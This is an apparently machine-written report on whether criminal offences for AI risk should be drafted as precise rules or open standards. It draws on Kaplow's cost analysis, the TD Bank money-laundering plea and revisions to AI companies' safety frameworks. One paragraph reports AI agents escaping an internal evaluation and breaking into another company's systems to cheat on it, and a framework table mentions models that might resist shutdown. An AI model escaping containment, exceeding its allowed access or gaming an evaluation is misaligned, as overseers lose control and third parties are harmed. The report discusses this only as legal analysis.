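# Rules versus standards in drafting criminal offences for AI risk

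## What is the difference between a rule and a standard in a criminal offence?

Rules and standards are two ways of writing a legal command. The lawmaker settles the content of a rule before people act, so a court only has to find the facts. "Do not exceed 55 miles per hour" is a rule because once the court knows the car's speed, it knows whether the driver broke the law. Part of a standard's content is left for whoever judges the conduct to settle afterward. "Do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard because the court must find out the car's speed and then decide whether it was too fast for that road on that day.

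Legislatures choose between rules and standards in every field of law, and they now face that choice with companies that develop artificial intelligence. A legislature could write a rule that makes it a crime to release a powerful AI model without first running certain tests, or a standard that makes it a crime to create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and leaves courts to decide which risks are unreasonable.

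The definitions and the speeding examples come from the Harvard legal economist Louis Kaplow, who used them in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) to compare what each form costs to write, follow and apply. The definitions depend only on when the law's content is decided, although in everyday speech "rule" also suggests something simple and rigid. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) separates how detailed a law is from when that detail is decided. A table of speed limits that vary with vehicle weight, road surface and visibility is detailed, but it is still a rule because the lawmaker has set every limit in advance. A standard can also be simple in practice, since a judge applying "excessive speed" might consider only the speedometer reading. Somebody who objects that a flat limit of 55 catches a safe driver on an empty motorway is therefore objecting to the law's crudeness, and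 a more detailed rule might answer the objection as well as a standard would.

Rules and standards are the ends of a scale, and few real laws sit at either end. "Excessive speed" already has some settled content, since it concerns speed and not the state of the tyres. Court decisions add more. If an appeal court holds that 70 miles per hour in fog is excessive, the next driver in fog faces something close to a rule. In this report, a "precise" law is one near the rule end, and an "open" law is one near the standard end. A law can be precise in this sense and still be blunt, as a ban on all AI models would be.

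### The parts of an offence

Each part of a criminal offence can be precise or open. The usual American reference for these parts is the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962 and that many states have drawn on. Under section 1.13, the elements of an offence include conduct (an act or a failure to act), the circumstances around it, and any result, such as the death in murder. Some offences, such as speeding, require no result. Most offences also require fault, meaning a state of mind, and every offence has a penalty.

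Section 2.02 has four levels of fault. A person acts purposely when they aim to cause the result, and knowingly when they are aware that it is practically certain. They act recklessly when they consciously run a risk, and negligently when they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed. If a statute doesn't specify a level of fault, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. A legislature can remove the fault requirement if it makes that purpose plain, but under section 2.05 the offence then drops to a "violation", a grade below crime.

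Recklessness matters most for AI offences. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and this disregard is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Whether the defendant was aware of the risk is a question of fact, though often hard to prove. The jury must then judge whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, given the size of the danger and the worth of the activity, and whether the defendant's behaviour as a whole was a gross deviation. The drafters knew how much they were leaving to the jury. Hawaii adopted the Code's definition in §702-206, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* says it is "impossible" to be precise about which risks a person may not ignore. It borrows an example from the Code's chief drafter, in which a surgeon knowingly runs a very high risk of killing a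 patient but is not reckless, because the operation serves a proper purpose. A numerical limit on risk could not replace the word "unjustifiable", because it would not take that purpose into account.

Recklessness can be an element of an offence that requires harm, such as manslaughter, or of one that requires only danger, which lawyers call a risk-creation offence. Section 211.2 of the Code creates an offence of the second kind. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* uses the same formula, making it a misdemeanour to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Some states punish the graver forms as felonies. The New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree* requires the prosecution to show "a grave risk of death" and circumstances of depraved indifference to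 human life. Hawaii reserves its felony for "widely dangerous means", those capable of causing widespread destruction, on the reasoning that someone who threatens many people is more dangerous than someone who threatens a few.

### Two specimen offences

Two invented offences make the choice concrete. The listed-tests offence is a rule:

> Deploying a covered model without first completing the tests listed in a schedule and filing the results with the regulator.

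A "covered model" is any AI model that falls within the statute's definition, which might turn on the computing power used in training. The "schedule" is an annex to the statute with the list of tests. The reckless-risk offence is a standard:

> Recklessly developing or deploying an AI system so as to create a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death to a large number of people.

The listed-tests offence consists of an act (deploying a model) in certain circumstances (the model is covered, and a test or filing is missing). It has no result element, and it does not require the model to pass the tests. A developer who runs every test, gets alarming results, files them and then releases the model has not committed this offence. A legislature could add a pass mark, but that would create a different kind of crime.

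In the reckless-risk offence, the result is a state of danger. At least four of the terms that define the offence are open-ended: "substantial", "unjustifiable", "a large number", and "gross deviation", which comes from the definition of recklessness. Drafting the offence on the Model Penal Code's pattern adds a complication, because the Code applies fault to every material element and one element here is itself a risk. Read literally, the offence covers a developer who consciously disregards a substantial risk that the system creates a substantial risk. The developer need not have believed that the danger was real. Awareness of a serious chance that it was real could be enough, provided that disregarding that chance was a gross deviation.

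Fault complicates the listed-tests offence too. The offence doesn't specify a level of fault, so under the Code's default the prosecution must prove that the developer at least consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the tests were incomplete. If a company plainly skipped a test, this requirement adds little to what the prosecution must prove. But if a contractor ran the tests badly and an executive had doubts about the work, the jury must decide whether the risk was unjustifiable and whether disregarding it was a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct. Those judgments make the offence slightly more like a standard. A drafter who wants a purer rule can require knowledge, or can drop the fault requirement and accept a lower penalty.

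An incident from July 2026 shows how much an offence's reach also depends on its other words. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes how AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to cheat on the evaluation. Nobody had released anything to the public, so the listed-tests offence would not cover this case unless the statute defined "deploying" to include internal use, as Slabe recommends. Even then, the offence might not apply, because the agents were still being tested. The reckless-risk offence does cover "developing", but a prosecutor would have to show a substantial risk of many deaths, and a break-in at a software company falls some way short of that.

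### Process or risk, rule or standard

The two specimens differ in the type of offence as well as in timing. The listed-tests offence imposes a process duty, a duty to carry out a safety step whether or not omitting it causes danger. The reckless-risk offence is a risk-creation offence. Either type can be precise or open, which gives four combinations, each with a counterpart in existing law.

| | Precise: the lawmaker settles the content before people act | Open: a court settles part of the content afterwards |
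|---|---|---|
| **Process duty** | The listed-tests offence. Existing counterpart: failing to file accurate reports of large cash transactions | Failing to maintain an "adequate" safety programme. Existing counterpart: failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme |
| **Risk-creation offence** | Releasing a model that scores above a fixed mark on a named weapons test. Existing counterpart: firing a gun in a populated area | The reckless-risk offence. Existing counterpart: reckless endangerment |

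The precise risk offence is the least familiar of the four. Suppose that a regulator names a test of how much a model can help a novice to make a biological weapon, and that the statute forbids the release of any model that scores above 60 per cent. The score is an imperfect stand-in for danger, since a model that scores 65 might be harmless behind good safeguards. The offence also catches different developers from a process duty. A company that does every safety check but releases a model that scores 65 commits the offence, while a company that does no checks and releases a feeble model does not. Under the listed-tests offence, if both models are covered, only the second company is guilty. The philosopher Frederick Schauer has analysed how stand-ins of this kind go wrong.

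Hawaii's law has both a standard and a rule for risk offences in a single section. Before 1972 the state had separate crimes for storing explosives in populated areas, releasing dangerous animals, scattering poisonous substances and so on. The commentary to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Reckless endangering in the second degree* explains that a general offence of recklessly placing another person in danger removed the need for a special law on "each dangerous instrument or act". In 1990, however, the legislature added a specific rule that a person commits the same misdemeanour by intentionally firing a gun in a populated or residential area or towards a road, with an exception for target ranges. Under this rule, a jury does not have to decide whether a particular shot endangered anybody, because the legislature had already concluded that shots in such places create an obvious risk.

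Open process duties are easier to find, and American banking has an important one. The Bank Secrecy Act, published on the federal government's GovInfo site, requires every financial institution to have a programme against money laundering with at least four parts: internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. An inspector could check those against a list. But the programme should also be "reasonably designed" and "risk-based", with more attention to riskier customers, and the Act does not specify how much attention is enough. Wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, or ten if the offender is breaking another federal law at the same time or the violation is part of a larger pattern of illegal activity.

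The October 2024 case against TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, centred on this duty. JURIST's *TD Bank pleads guilty to violating anti-money laundering law* (2024) describes the violation as "willful failure to maintain an adequate anti-money laundering program". The subsection that creates the duty does not use the word "adequate", which is shorthand for everything the subsection leaves to judgement. Judgement was needed because the bank had the parts of a programme on paper. According to the Justice Department's announcement, republished as the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the problem was how the programme operated. Executives held its budget flat while profits and risks grew. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, and from 2018 to April 2024 it left 92 per cent of its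 transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank and its parent company agreed to pay over $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case.

The same plea covered a precise process duty, to file accurate reports on large cash transactions. Employees had taken deposits of well over $10,000 and left the name of the person who handed over the cash out of the required reports. A prosecutor can prove that with the deposit and the form, but proving that the programme was inadequate requires a view of what a bank of that size should have been doing. The bank pleaded guilty, so it is unknown how a jury would have handled that question. The case was also not a close one, because regulators and the bank's own auditors had been raising concerns about the monitoring for years.

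The duty's openness has since drawn complaints. In a summary of proposed reforms, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2026) concedes that its existing programme rules "do not provide standards for program effectiveness" and wants to move banks away from a "check-the-box" exercise. Both problems can exist at once because examiners and compliance departments can turn a duty that is open in statute into a set of checklists. The proposal, set out in FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), separates establishing a programme from maintaining it. Once a bank had established one, FinCEN would generally act only on a "significant or systemic" failure to maintain it, which is another open test. In late October 2026, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the agencies' new programme rules as proposals.

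Slabe cites the TD Bank case as evidence that Congress is willing to make a company's compliance failure a crime in itself. A similar AI statute would punish a developer for wilfully failing to maintain an adequate safety programme, and a court would decide what an adequate programme must contain.

### Three meanings of "before" and "after"

Writers on AI law often sort proposals into "ex ante" (before the event) and "ex post" (after the event) without saying which of at least three possible events they mean.

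Rules and standards differ in when the law's content is set. When the state steps in is a separate question. Officials can inspect a laboratory or refuse a licence before a release, whereas a prosecution always follows the conduct it punishes. Whether an offence requires that somebody has suffered harm is also a separate question.

A law can leave its content to be decided after the act and still apply before any harm occurs, and the reverse is also possible. Under the reckless-risk offence, a court decides at trial which risks were unjustifiable, but a prosecutor could bring the case before anyone is harmed. A crime of causing death while driving above 55 miles per hour would fix the speed limit in advance but apply only after someone had died. If a licensing statute allows the release only of models that a regulator finds "acceptably safe", its wording is as open as that of the reckless-risk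 offence, but the developer gets the answer from the regulator before release and not from a jury.

Slabe's proposal falls on the "after" side in nearly every respect. A company would commit the offence if an AI system it had developed and deployed caused harm above a statutory threshold, unless the company proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. The state would act only after the harm had happened, and the court would decide at trial what was reasonable. Only the threshold would be fixed in advance. Slabe would treat a missed reporting deadline or a skipped audit instead as a regulatory breach, which need not depend on anyone's state of mind.

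A common argument for precise duties rests on confusing these meanings. According to this argument, AI law must consist of rules because society cannot wait for a catastrophe before it acts. That is a reason not to make harm an element of the offence, but it does not favour the listed-tests offence over the reckless-risk offence, because neither requires harm. The argument does have some practical support, since a missing test report comes to light when a filing date passes, while a prosecutor may not learn of a hidden danger until it has killed someone.

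## When is it cheaper to write the law's content in advance?

Somebody has to work out which tests an AI developer should run and how much danger is too much. Under the listed-tests offence, the legislature does that work before anyone releases a model. Under the reckless-risk offence, developers and their lawyers do it at each release by guessing what a court would decide, and a court does it again whenever a prosecutor brings a case. Writing the content in advance costs more at the start, so it is cheaper overall only if enough decisions depend on that content.

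Economists began to study this trade-off in the 1970s. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, Ehrlich and Posner (1974) treated a law's precision as something a lawmaker chooses by weighing costs. A more precise law takes more effort to write but less to apply, and it changes how people behave. Kaplow (1992) built on their work but separated when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, which they had put on a single scale of precision.

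### Enactment, advice and enforcement

In Kaplow's model, a lawmaker first enacts a rule or a standard. People considering an act then decide whether to pay for legal advice, and whether and how to go ahead. Later, an enforcer examines some of the acts and applies the law to them.

The rule and the standard in the model have the same content, so a court applying the standard would find a chemical hazardous if the legislature would have banned it. They differ in who pays to discover that content and how many times. A rule costs more to enact because the legislature has to investigate before writing it. A standard costs more at both later stages, because a lawyer has to predict a court's judgement instead of looking up the answer, and the court has to hear evidence on what the law should require as well as on what the defendant did.

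Seven quantities describe these costs. The right-hand column gives invented values for an AI example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *k* | Extra cost of enacting a rule instead of a standard | $60 million |
| *n* | Number of acts the law governs | 30 deployment decisions a year |
| *c* | Extra cost of advice on one act under a standard | $1 million |
| *c_r* | Cost of advice on one act under a rule | $0.2 million |
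| *p* | Chance that an act leads to a case | 0.005, or 1 in 200 |
| *e* | Extra cost of one case under a standard | $20 million |
| *I* | Value of knowing the law before one act | More than $1.2 million |

The value *I* comes from better decisions. A developer who learns that the law requires a safeguard may add it and prevent some harm. A developer who learns that a release is lawful may release a useful product it would otherwise have shelved.

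Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends on who takes legal advice. If nobody does, people act on the same guesses under either form, and the only later difference is the cost of cases. The *n* acts lead to *np* cases, each costing *e* more under a standard. A rule is therefore more expensive overall when its extra drafting cost, *k*, exceeds *npe*.

If everybody takes advice under both forms, they learn the same content and behave the same way, but the standard now adds *c* to the cost of every act. The rule is more expensive only when *k* > *nc* + *npe*. The value of *p* may also change, since informed people take different precautions and so go to court more or less often.

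Advice can also be worth buying under the rule but too expensive under the standard, which happens when *I* is greater than *c_r* but less than *c_r* + *c*. People then behave differently under the two forms, and each act under the rule brings a net gain of *I* − *c_r*. This gain is always smaller than *c*, because *I* is less than *c_r* + *c*. The number of cases also differs, so the comparison has to include the total cost of enforcement under each form. The rule is more expensive when *k* exceeds *n*(*I* − *c_r*) plus the amount by which enforcing the standard costs more than enforcing the rule.

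Kaplow illustrates the choice with hazardous chemicals. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids the release of "hazardous" ones. If thousands of dry cleaners pour away the same solvent, a legislature can pay for one study of its toxicity and list the solvent if it is hazardous. Under the standard, the cleaners' lawyers and the courts would have to investigate the same question repeatedly. But if a single laboratory makes a rare compound once, covering it by rule would require the legislature to study every compound a laboratory might make, and nobody would ever use most of the results. Rules are therefore cheaper when the same act is common, because the cost of the study is spread over many cases, and standards are cheaper when acts vary so much that each study would apply to only a few.

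A detailed rule can be worthwhile even if most people never read it. Kaplow's example is a set of complicated rules about which roads a vehicle carrying dangerous cargo may use. Most drivers never carry such cargo and ignore the rules, but those who carry it regularly have good reason to learn them. Likewise, the many software companies that never build a covered model would not have to pay for legal advice about a long schedule of tests for such models.

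### Thirty deployment decisions a year

With the invented values, developers take advice on every deployment, because knowing the law is worth more to them than the $1.2 million that advice on the reckless-risk offence costs. Each decision then costs $1.1 million more on average under that offence than under the listed-tests offence. Extra advice accounts for $1 million of the difference, and the other $100,000 comes from a 1 in 200 chance of a case that costs an extra $20 million.

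If the schedule of tests stays the same for four years, it governs 120 decisions. Over that time, the standard's extra cost is $132 million, while writing the rule costs $60 million, so the rule is cheaper by $72 million. If the legislature has to replace the schedule after one year, the standard's extra cost is only $33 million and the standard is cheaper. The two forms break even at about 55 decisions, or 1.8 years. Which form is cheaper therefore depends largely on how quickly AI makes a list of tests obsolete.

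Nearly all of the rule's advantage comes from cheaper advice. If developers took no advice, the standard's extra cost over four years would be $12 million, and the rule would need 600 decisions, or 20 years, to pay for itself. If they took advice but the standard made it only $100,000 more expensive, the rule would need 300 decisions, or 10 years. If knowing the law were worth only $0.8 million per decision, developers would take advice on the rule but not on the standard. The gain from the rule would then be $0.6 million per decision, or $72 million over four years, which is slightly more than the cost of writing it, before counting any difference in enforcement costs.

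The example also assumes that one schedule suits every deployment. Suppose the 120 decisions divide equally among chatbots, coding agents, biology models and systems that control robots, and each kind needs its own $60 million schedule. The legislature would then spend $240 million to save $132 million. But if 90 of the 120 decisions concerned chatbots, a $60 million schedule for chatbots alone would save $99 million, and the legislature could leave the other kinds to the standard.

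### How quickly would courts fill in the standard?

Courts follow precedent, but the analysis so far has assumed that every lawyer and every court must work out a standard's content afresh. Kaplow accounts for precedent by treating a court's first decision as turning the standard into a rule for later acts of the same kind. The legislature can then either work out the content now or wait for a court to do it. Waiting avoids the work if no dispute arises, and if one does, the court has a real set of facts in front of it. But everyone who acts before the first decision has to manage without it.

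In the AI example, one case is expected per 200 decisions, so the first takes 6.7 years to arrive on average, and the chance of having any case within four years is about 45 per cent. Even if the first case fully settled the law's content, developers would still make about 90 of the 120 decisions, on average, before then. The standard's extra cost over the four years would fall from $132 million to about $99 million, and the rule would still be cheaper.

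More prosecutions would change that result. Suppose 1 decision in 10 leads to a case. Without precedent, the standard's extra cost over four years rises to $360 million because of the many expensive trials. With precedent, the first case comes after about ten decisions, or four months, and ends the uncertainty. The extra cost is then about $30 million, half the cost of writing the rule. The rule and the standard cost about the same at one case per 40 decisions. So a legislature has some reason to let the courts decide the law's content if it expects regular prosecutions, but not if it is writing an offence for rare and extreme conduct.

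Criminal cases are also a poor source of precedent. A jury normally gives a verdict without reasons, and a guilty plea, like TD Bank's, does not settle what the statute's open terms mean. In the United States, prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, so if a jury acquits because it reads "unjustifiable" generously, no appeal court reviews that reading. Eric Posner observes in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997) that courts tend to turn a line of cases into a rule when earlier decisions treat recurring facts in similar ways, and tend to restate the standard when the decisions are few or inconsistent. A handful of AI prosecutions, each about a different model and a different danger, would probably do little to clarify "substantial and unjustifiable".

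Bodies other than courts can also supply the law's content. Kaplow points out that if everyone knows an adjudicator will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, a standard works almost like a rule that incorporates the study. A government institute could lower the cost of advice under the reckless-risk offence, without changing the statute, by publishing its view of what testing is adequate. This would work only if developers believed that juries would follow the institute's view, and somebody would still have to pay for the study.

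### What changes when the penalty is prison?

The mathematical appendix to Kaplow's article assumes that people who cause harm pay damages equal to the harm, rather than going to prison. It also assumes that they are risk-neutral, meaning that they regard a 1 in 100 chance of paying $100 million as no worse than paying $1 million for certain. Under these assumptions, advice is worth as much to the person who buys it as to society, because that person bears all the consequences of the act. Kaplow notes that people may buy too much or too little information in four situations, all of which could arise with an AI offence: when courts make errors, when people misjudge what the information is worth, when it helps them get round the law, or when liability depends on falling below a standard of care, as in negligence.

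The threat of prison makes advice under a standard more expensive. A company can insure against some damages and spread the rest among its shareholders, but an executive has to serve a sentence in person. Executives who face an uncertain chance of prison will pay for second and third legal opinions, which raises *c*, and some will abandon projects that a court would have allowed. The formulas leave out the anxiety and the abandoned projects, but these are also losses, and they arise mostly under standards. However, Kaplow looked briefly at how non-monetary punishment and risk aversion affect the case for detailed laws and concluded that few generalisations are possible.

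A prison sentence also uses up public money and years of somebody's life, whereas damages move money from one person to another. Kaplow argues that this can be a reason to punish people less if they broke the law by mistake, because people who misunderstand the law comply less often and the state ends up punishing more of them. People are more likely to misunderstand a standard than a rule, so this burden also counts against standards. The fault requirement removes part of the problem, since a developer who never noticed a risk is not reckless. But it does not protect a developer who noticed the risk and sincerely thought it worth running, if the jury disagrees.

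Very large harms distort the value of information in the other direction. A company whose model could kill ten thousand people could never pay full compensation for those deaths, so finding out how dangerous the model is may be worth far less to the company than to everybody else. Recklessness also requires awareness of the risk, so a study that reveals a danger could become the prosecution's best evidence, which gives executives another reason not to commission it. The listed-tests offence removes that choice by making the tests compulsory.

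Precise duties also have information problems. The listed-tests offence relies on developers to report on themselves, and Kaplow finds that self-reporting tends to be efficient when the people reporting can learn the facts much more cheaply than the government can. AI developers plainly can, because they have the models and the engineers. But he adds that more precise reporting duties lead some people to gather information only to decide what to report, without changing how they behave. The specimen offence encourages this because it has no pass mark.

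The small number of AI developers is a reason to prefer the standard. A speed limit governs millions of car journeys, whereas the cost of a rule here has to be recovered from thirty decisions a year. The same few companies also keep asking similar questions, so a law firm that has written one long opinion on the reckless-risk offence can reuse much of it for the next release. If reuse cut the average extra cost of advice from $1 million to $0.4 million, the rule would take four years to break even. On the other hand, companies of this size do take advice before they act, and a rule saves the most when they do.

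The hardest assumption to keep is that the rule and the standard have the same content. It implies that the legislature can find the right tests if it pays enough, and nobody can yet be sure of that for AI. Even a small error in the tests can erase the rule's advantage, which in the four-year example is $72 million over 120 deployments, or $0.6 million each. The advantage is lost if the schedule makes developers spend more than $0.6 million per deployment on useless tests, or if it misses a serious danger. If each life is valued at $10 million, a disaster that kills 10,000 people costs $100 billion, so an extra 6 in a million chance of one per deployment would cancel the rule's advantage.

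A legislature that does not know what to require therefore has a reason to prefer the standard, provided that somebody will know more by the time of the trial. Otherwise the court will have to guess too, and developers will have had to predict its guess. If the standard led developers to take precautions that were worse by the same 6 in a million, it would do as much damage as the flawed schedule. For an offence aimed at catastrophe, the costs of drafting, advice and trials should therefore decide the choice only when both forms would lead developers to take about equally good precautions.

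This analysis assumes that the law exists to guide people before they act. Kaplow says the analysis must change when a proceeding is about future behaviour, as when a state grants a licence or locks up somebody dangerous. Accuracy in the proceeding then matters more, because the outcome directly controls what happens next, and it matters less whether the person could have learned the details of the law beforehand. If a legislature mainly wants to remove reckless executives from the industry, the high cost of advice under a standard is a weaker objection. Criminal law also aims to punish people in proportion to their blame, which none of the seven quantities measures.

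### Who knows what compliance costs?

Eric Posner doubts that a legislature could ever carry out these calculations. It would need to know the cost of writing the rule, the price of legal advice, the cost of trials and the chance of an accident, both when people know the law and when they do not. If it holds hearings thorough enough to supply all those numbers, he argues, it will also learn what the law should require and may as well enact the rule. If the hearings cover only the choice between a rule and a standard, the legislature must first decide whether they are worth holding, which raises the same kind of problem again, without end. He thinks this is a serious problem when the point of a law is to save lawmakers effort, though not fatal to economic analysis in general. He adds that in practice legislatures rarely reason this way and mostly copy earlier statutes, foreign laws or the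 decisions of judges.

The AI example suggests that the first part of this objection is too strong. It is much easier to find out how many large models companies release each year, and roughly what their lawyers charge, than to find out which tests reveal a dangerous model. Rough numbers can also be enough. If advice on the standard costs at least $1 million more per decision and the schedule will last four years, the rule is cheaper even if trials cost nothing extra. Posner's objection is stronger when applied to the four-year estimate, because a legislature that could predict how long its list of tests would stay useful would already know a great deal about what should be on it.

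A legislature mostly does not know what a safety measure would cost a developer, but the developer does. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models this problem, using bank regulation as its main example. A regulator is deciding whether to require a costly safety measure from every firm. The measure is worthwhile only at firms where it is cheap, but the requirement must be the same for all. Under a rule, the regulator announces the requirement first, using its best estimate of the firms' costs. Under a standard, the firms act first, each guessing what the regulator will eventually demand. The regulator sees how many have adopted the measure, infers how expensive it is across the industry, and then sets the requirement. Firms that did too little then have to catch up, and firms that did too much may undo what they did,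 in either case at a cost.

One of their numerical examples, scaled up to millions of dollars, shows how a standard can do better than a rule. Each firm that adopts the measure produces a public benefit of $50 million. Adoption costs some firms $10 million and others $100 million, and the regulator thinks any proportion of low-cost and high-cost firms equally likely. Changing course later costs a firm $5 million. A regulator that has to write a rule expects an average cost of $55 million per firm, which is more than the benefit, so it requires nothing and the public gains nothing. Under a standard, the low-cost firms adopt the measure at once and the high-cost firms wait. If more than 55 per cent have adopted it, the regulator requires it from every firm. Otherwise the regulator requires nothing, and the low-cost firms abandon the measure. After subtracting the cost of changing course, the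 public gains an average of $7.6 million per firm. The gain falls to $4.6 million if the regulator starts with a better idea of the proportion, so that extreme values are less likely, because it then learns less by watching what firms do.

This advantage depends on changes being cheap. Once changing course costs more than the measure costs a low-cost firm ($10 million in the example), all the firms do the same thing, and the regulator learns nothing from watching them.

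It also depends on there being many firms. A small firm cannot affect what the regulator concludes about the industry, but a dominant firm can. Kotowski and colleagues work through the extreme case of a single firm. If doing little at first led to a lenient requirement, a firm with low costs would do little to pass itself off as one with high costs. If doing little led to a strict requirement, even a firm with high costs would adopt the measure at once to avoid paying for the change later. In both cases, the two types of firm behave alike, so the regulator learns nothing about their costs. When changes are very expensive, the firm can also do the minimum, knowing that the regulator will not think it worthwhile to make the firm start again. A rule prevents this because the regulator commits itself before the firm acts. A standard can still be better for a single firm when changes are moderately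 expensive. The firm adopts the measure at first, the regulator sets a lenient requirement, and the firm gives the measure up only if its costs are high.

Advanced AI is closer to the case of a single firm than to the case of many, since a few companies build most of the leading models. The cost of changing course also depends on the safety measure. A developer can add a filter to a finished model fairly cheaply, but changing the training data may mean training the model again. On this reasoning, a legislature has more cause to write precise duties about training than about filters, because a company could otherwise train a model first and leave the legislature to decide whether to require an expensive change.

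The model fits a regulator better than it fits a criminal court. Kotowski and colleagues exclude fines and imprisonment, so a firm that does too little only has to make up the shortfall later. A developer convicted of the reckless-risk offence could not undo the conviction by adding safety measures afterwards, and the threat of prison should make developers less willing to do the minimum and wait. The model also assumes that the regulator knows how much good the safety measure does, which for AI may be harder to find out than its cost.

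Strategic behaviour could still affect a criminal trial. A jury needs some idea of normal conduct to find a "gross deviation" from it, and if only five companies do this work, their habits are the obvious evidence. Each company then has a reason to keep its precautions modest, because its current practice helps define what will count as normal if one of them is tried.

A rule is open to this kind of manipulation until the legislature has written it. In *General and Specific Legal Rules*, Mahoney and Sanchirico point out that rule-makers usually get their information from the companies they regulate, which may try to slant the rule in their own favour. The danger is greater when a rule applies to one specific activity. They show that the public is sometimes better off if the rule-maker has to write a single rule for several activities, even though it fits each of them less closely. A schedule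 of AI tests would need a lot of help from developers, who know their own models best. If each type of model had its own schedule, the one or two companies that build that type would give most of the advice on it and would have the most to gain from slanting that advice.

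## How long would an AI safety rule stay correct, and can AI lower the cost of writing one?

With the invented costs above, a schedule of tests has to last about 22 months before it is cheaper than the reckless-risk offence. AI companies have been writing similar lists for themselves since 2023, and the dates of their revisions give a rough idea of how long such a list lasts.

### Twelve revisions in under three years

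The lists are part of the companies' frontier safety frameworks. In its framework, a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for them and what protections it will add if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, names twelve companies that had published a framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

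By July 2026 these three companies had revised their frameworks twelve times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* both contain changelogs. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* gives only dates, but the company described the second version in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) covers the third version, and an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, covers the fourth.

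| Company and version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Dropped tests fixed in advance; extended the testing interval from three months to six; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the AI-research threshold in two |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the range of insiders its security must withstand |
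| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the policy; added risk reports and public safety goals; dropped its unconditional promise to pause |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Reworded the AI-research threshold |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let its oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
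| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Reworded the AI-research threshold again; changed who sees full risk reports |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | Dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks; moved nuclear risks to a research list; gave safety drills lower priority; added reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Strengthened security |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation; extended reviews to models that might resist shutdown |
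| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Added a new tier of capability levels; raised a security standard; merged two categories of risk |

Some of these changes, such as letting Anthropic's trust approve outside reviewers, would not affect a schedule of tests. But six of Anthropic's eight revisions altered the definition of at least one dangerous ability, and a test has to detect whatever the definition describes. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been the least stable. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024, split it in March 2025 and redefined it three times in 2026. Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A legislature that copied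 the first wording would have needed four amendments in 21 months to keep up.

Testing methods went out of date too. Anthropic's first policy specified how much computing power to use when drawing out a model's best performance, and how large a safety margin to leave below a threshold. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024 because new research can make such methods obsolete. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them. OpenAI had been checking its safeguards by rerunning its capability tests with the safeguards in place, an approach it called "flawed" in April 2025. A statute that copied these methods in 2023 would still have required them after the companies abandoned them.

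AI companies sometimes revise their lists of tracked dangers in opposite directions. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025 and left it to its usage policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, a closely related danger, to its own framework. A legislature writing a schedule that autumn would have had to choose between the two approaches, and waiting for the next revision might not have helped.

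Companies also revise their frameworks for reasons other than new knowledge. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, judged that the delay had improved the tests, and extended the interval to six months. Competition explains some of the larger changes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Centre for the Governance of AI) recalls that Anthropic first promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic withdrew the unconditional promise in 2026, arguing that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that it would consider releasing "high risk" models with safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. A legislature has less reason to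 amend a rule to match changes driven by competition, because a statute binds the rivals too.

A framework can also be out of date well before its owner revises it. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the "Critical" level of danger. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that level of hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI had to add new safeguards, including monitoring whenever Astra used software tools, before it had published the update. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explained that the company needed an approach extending beyond the framework.

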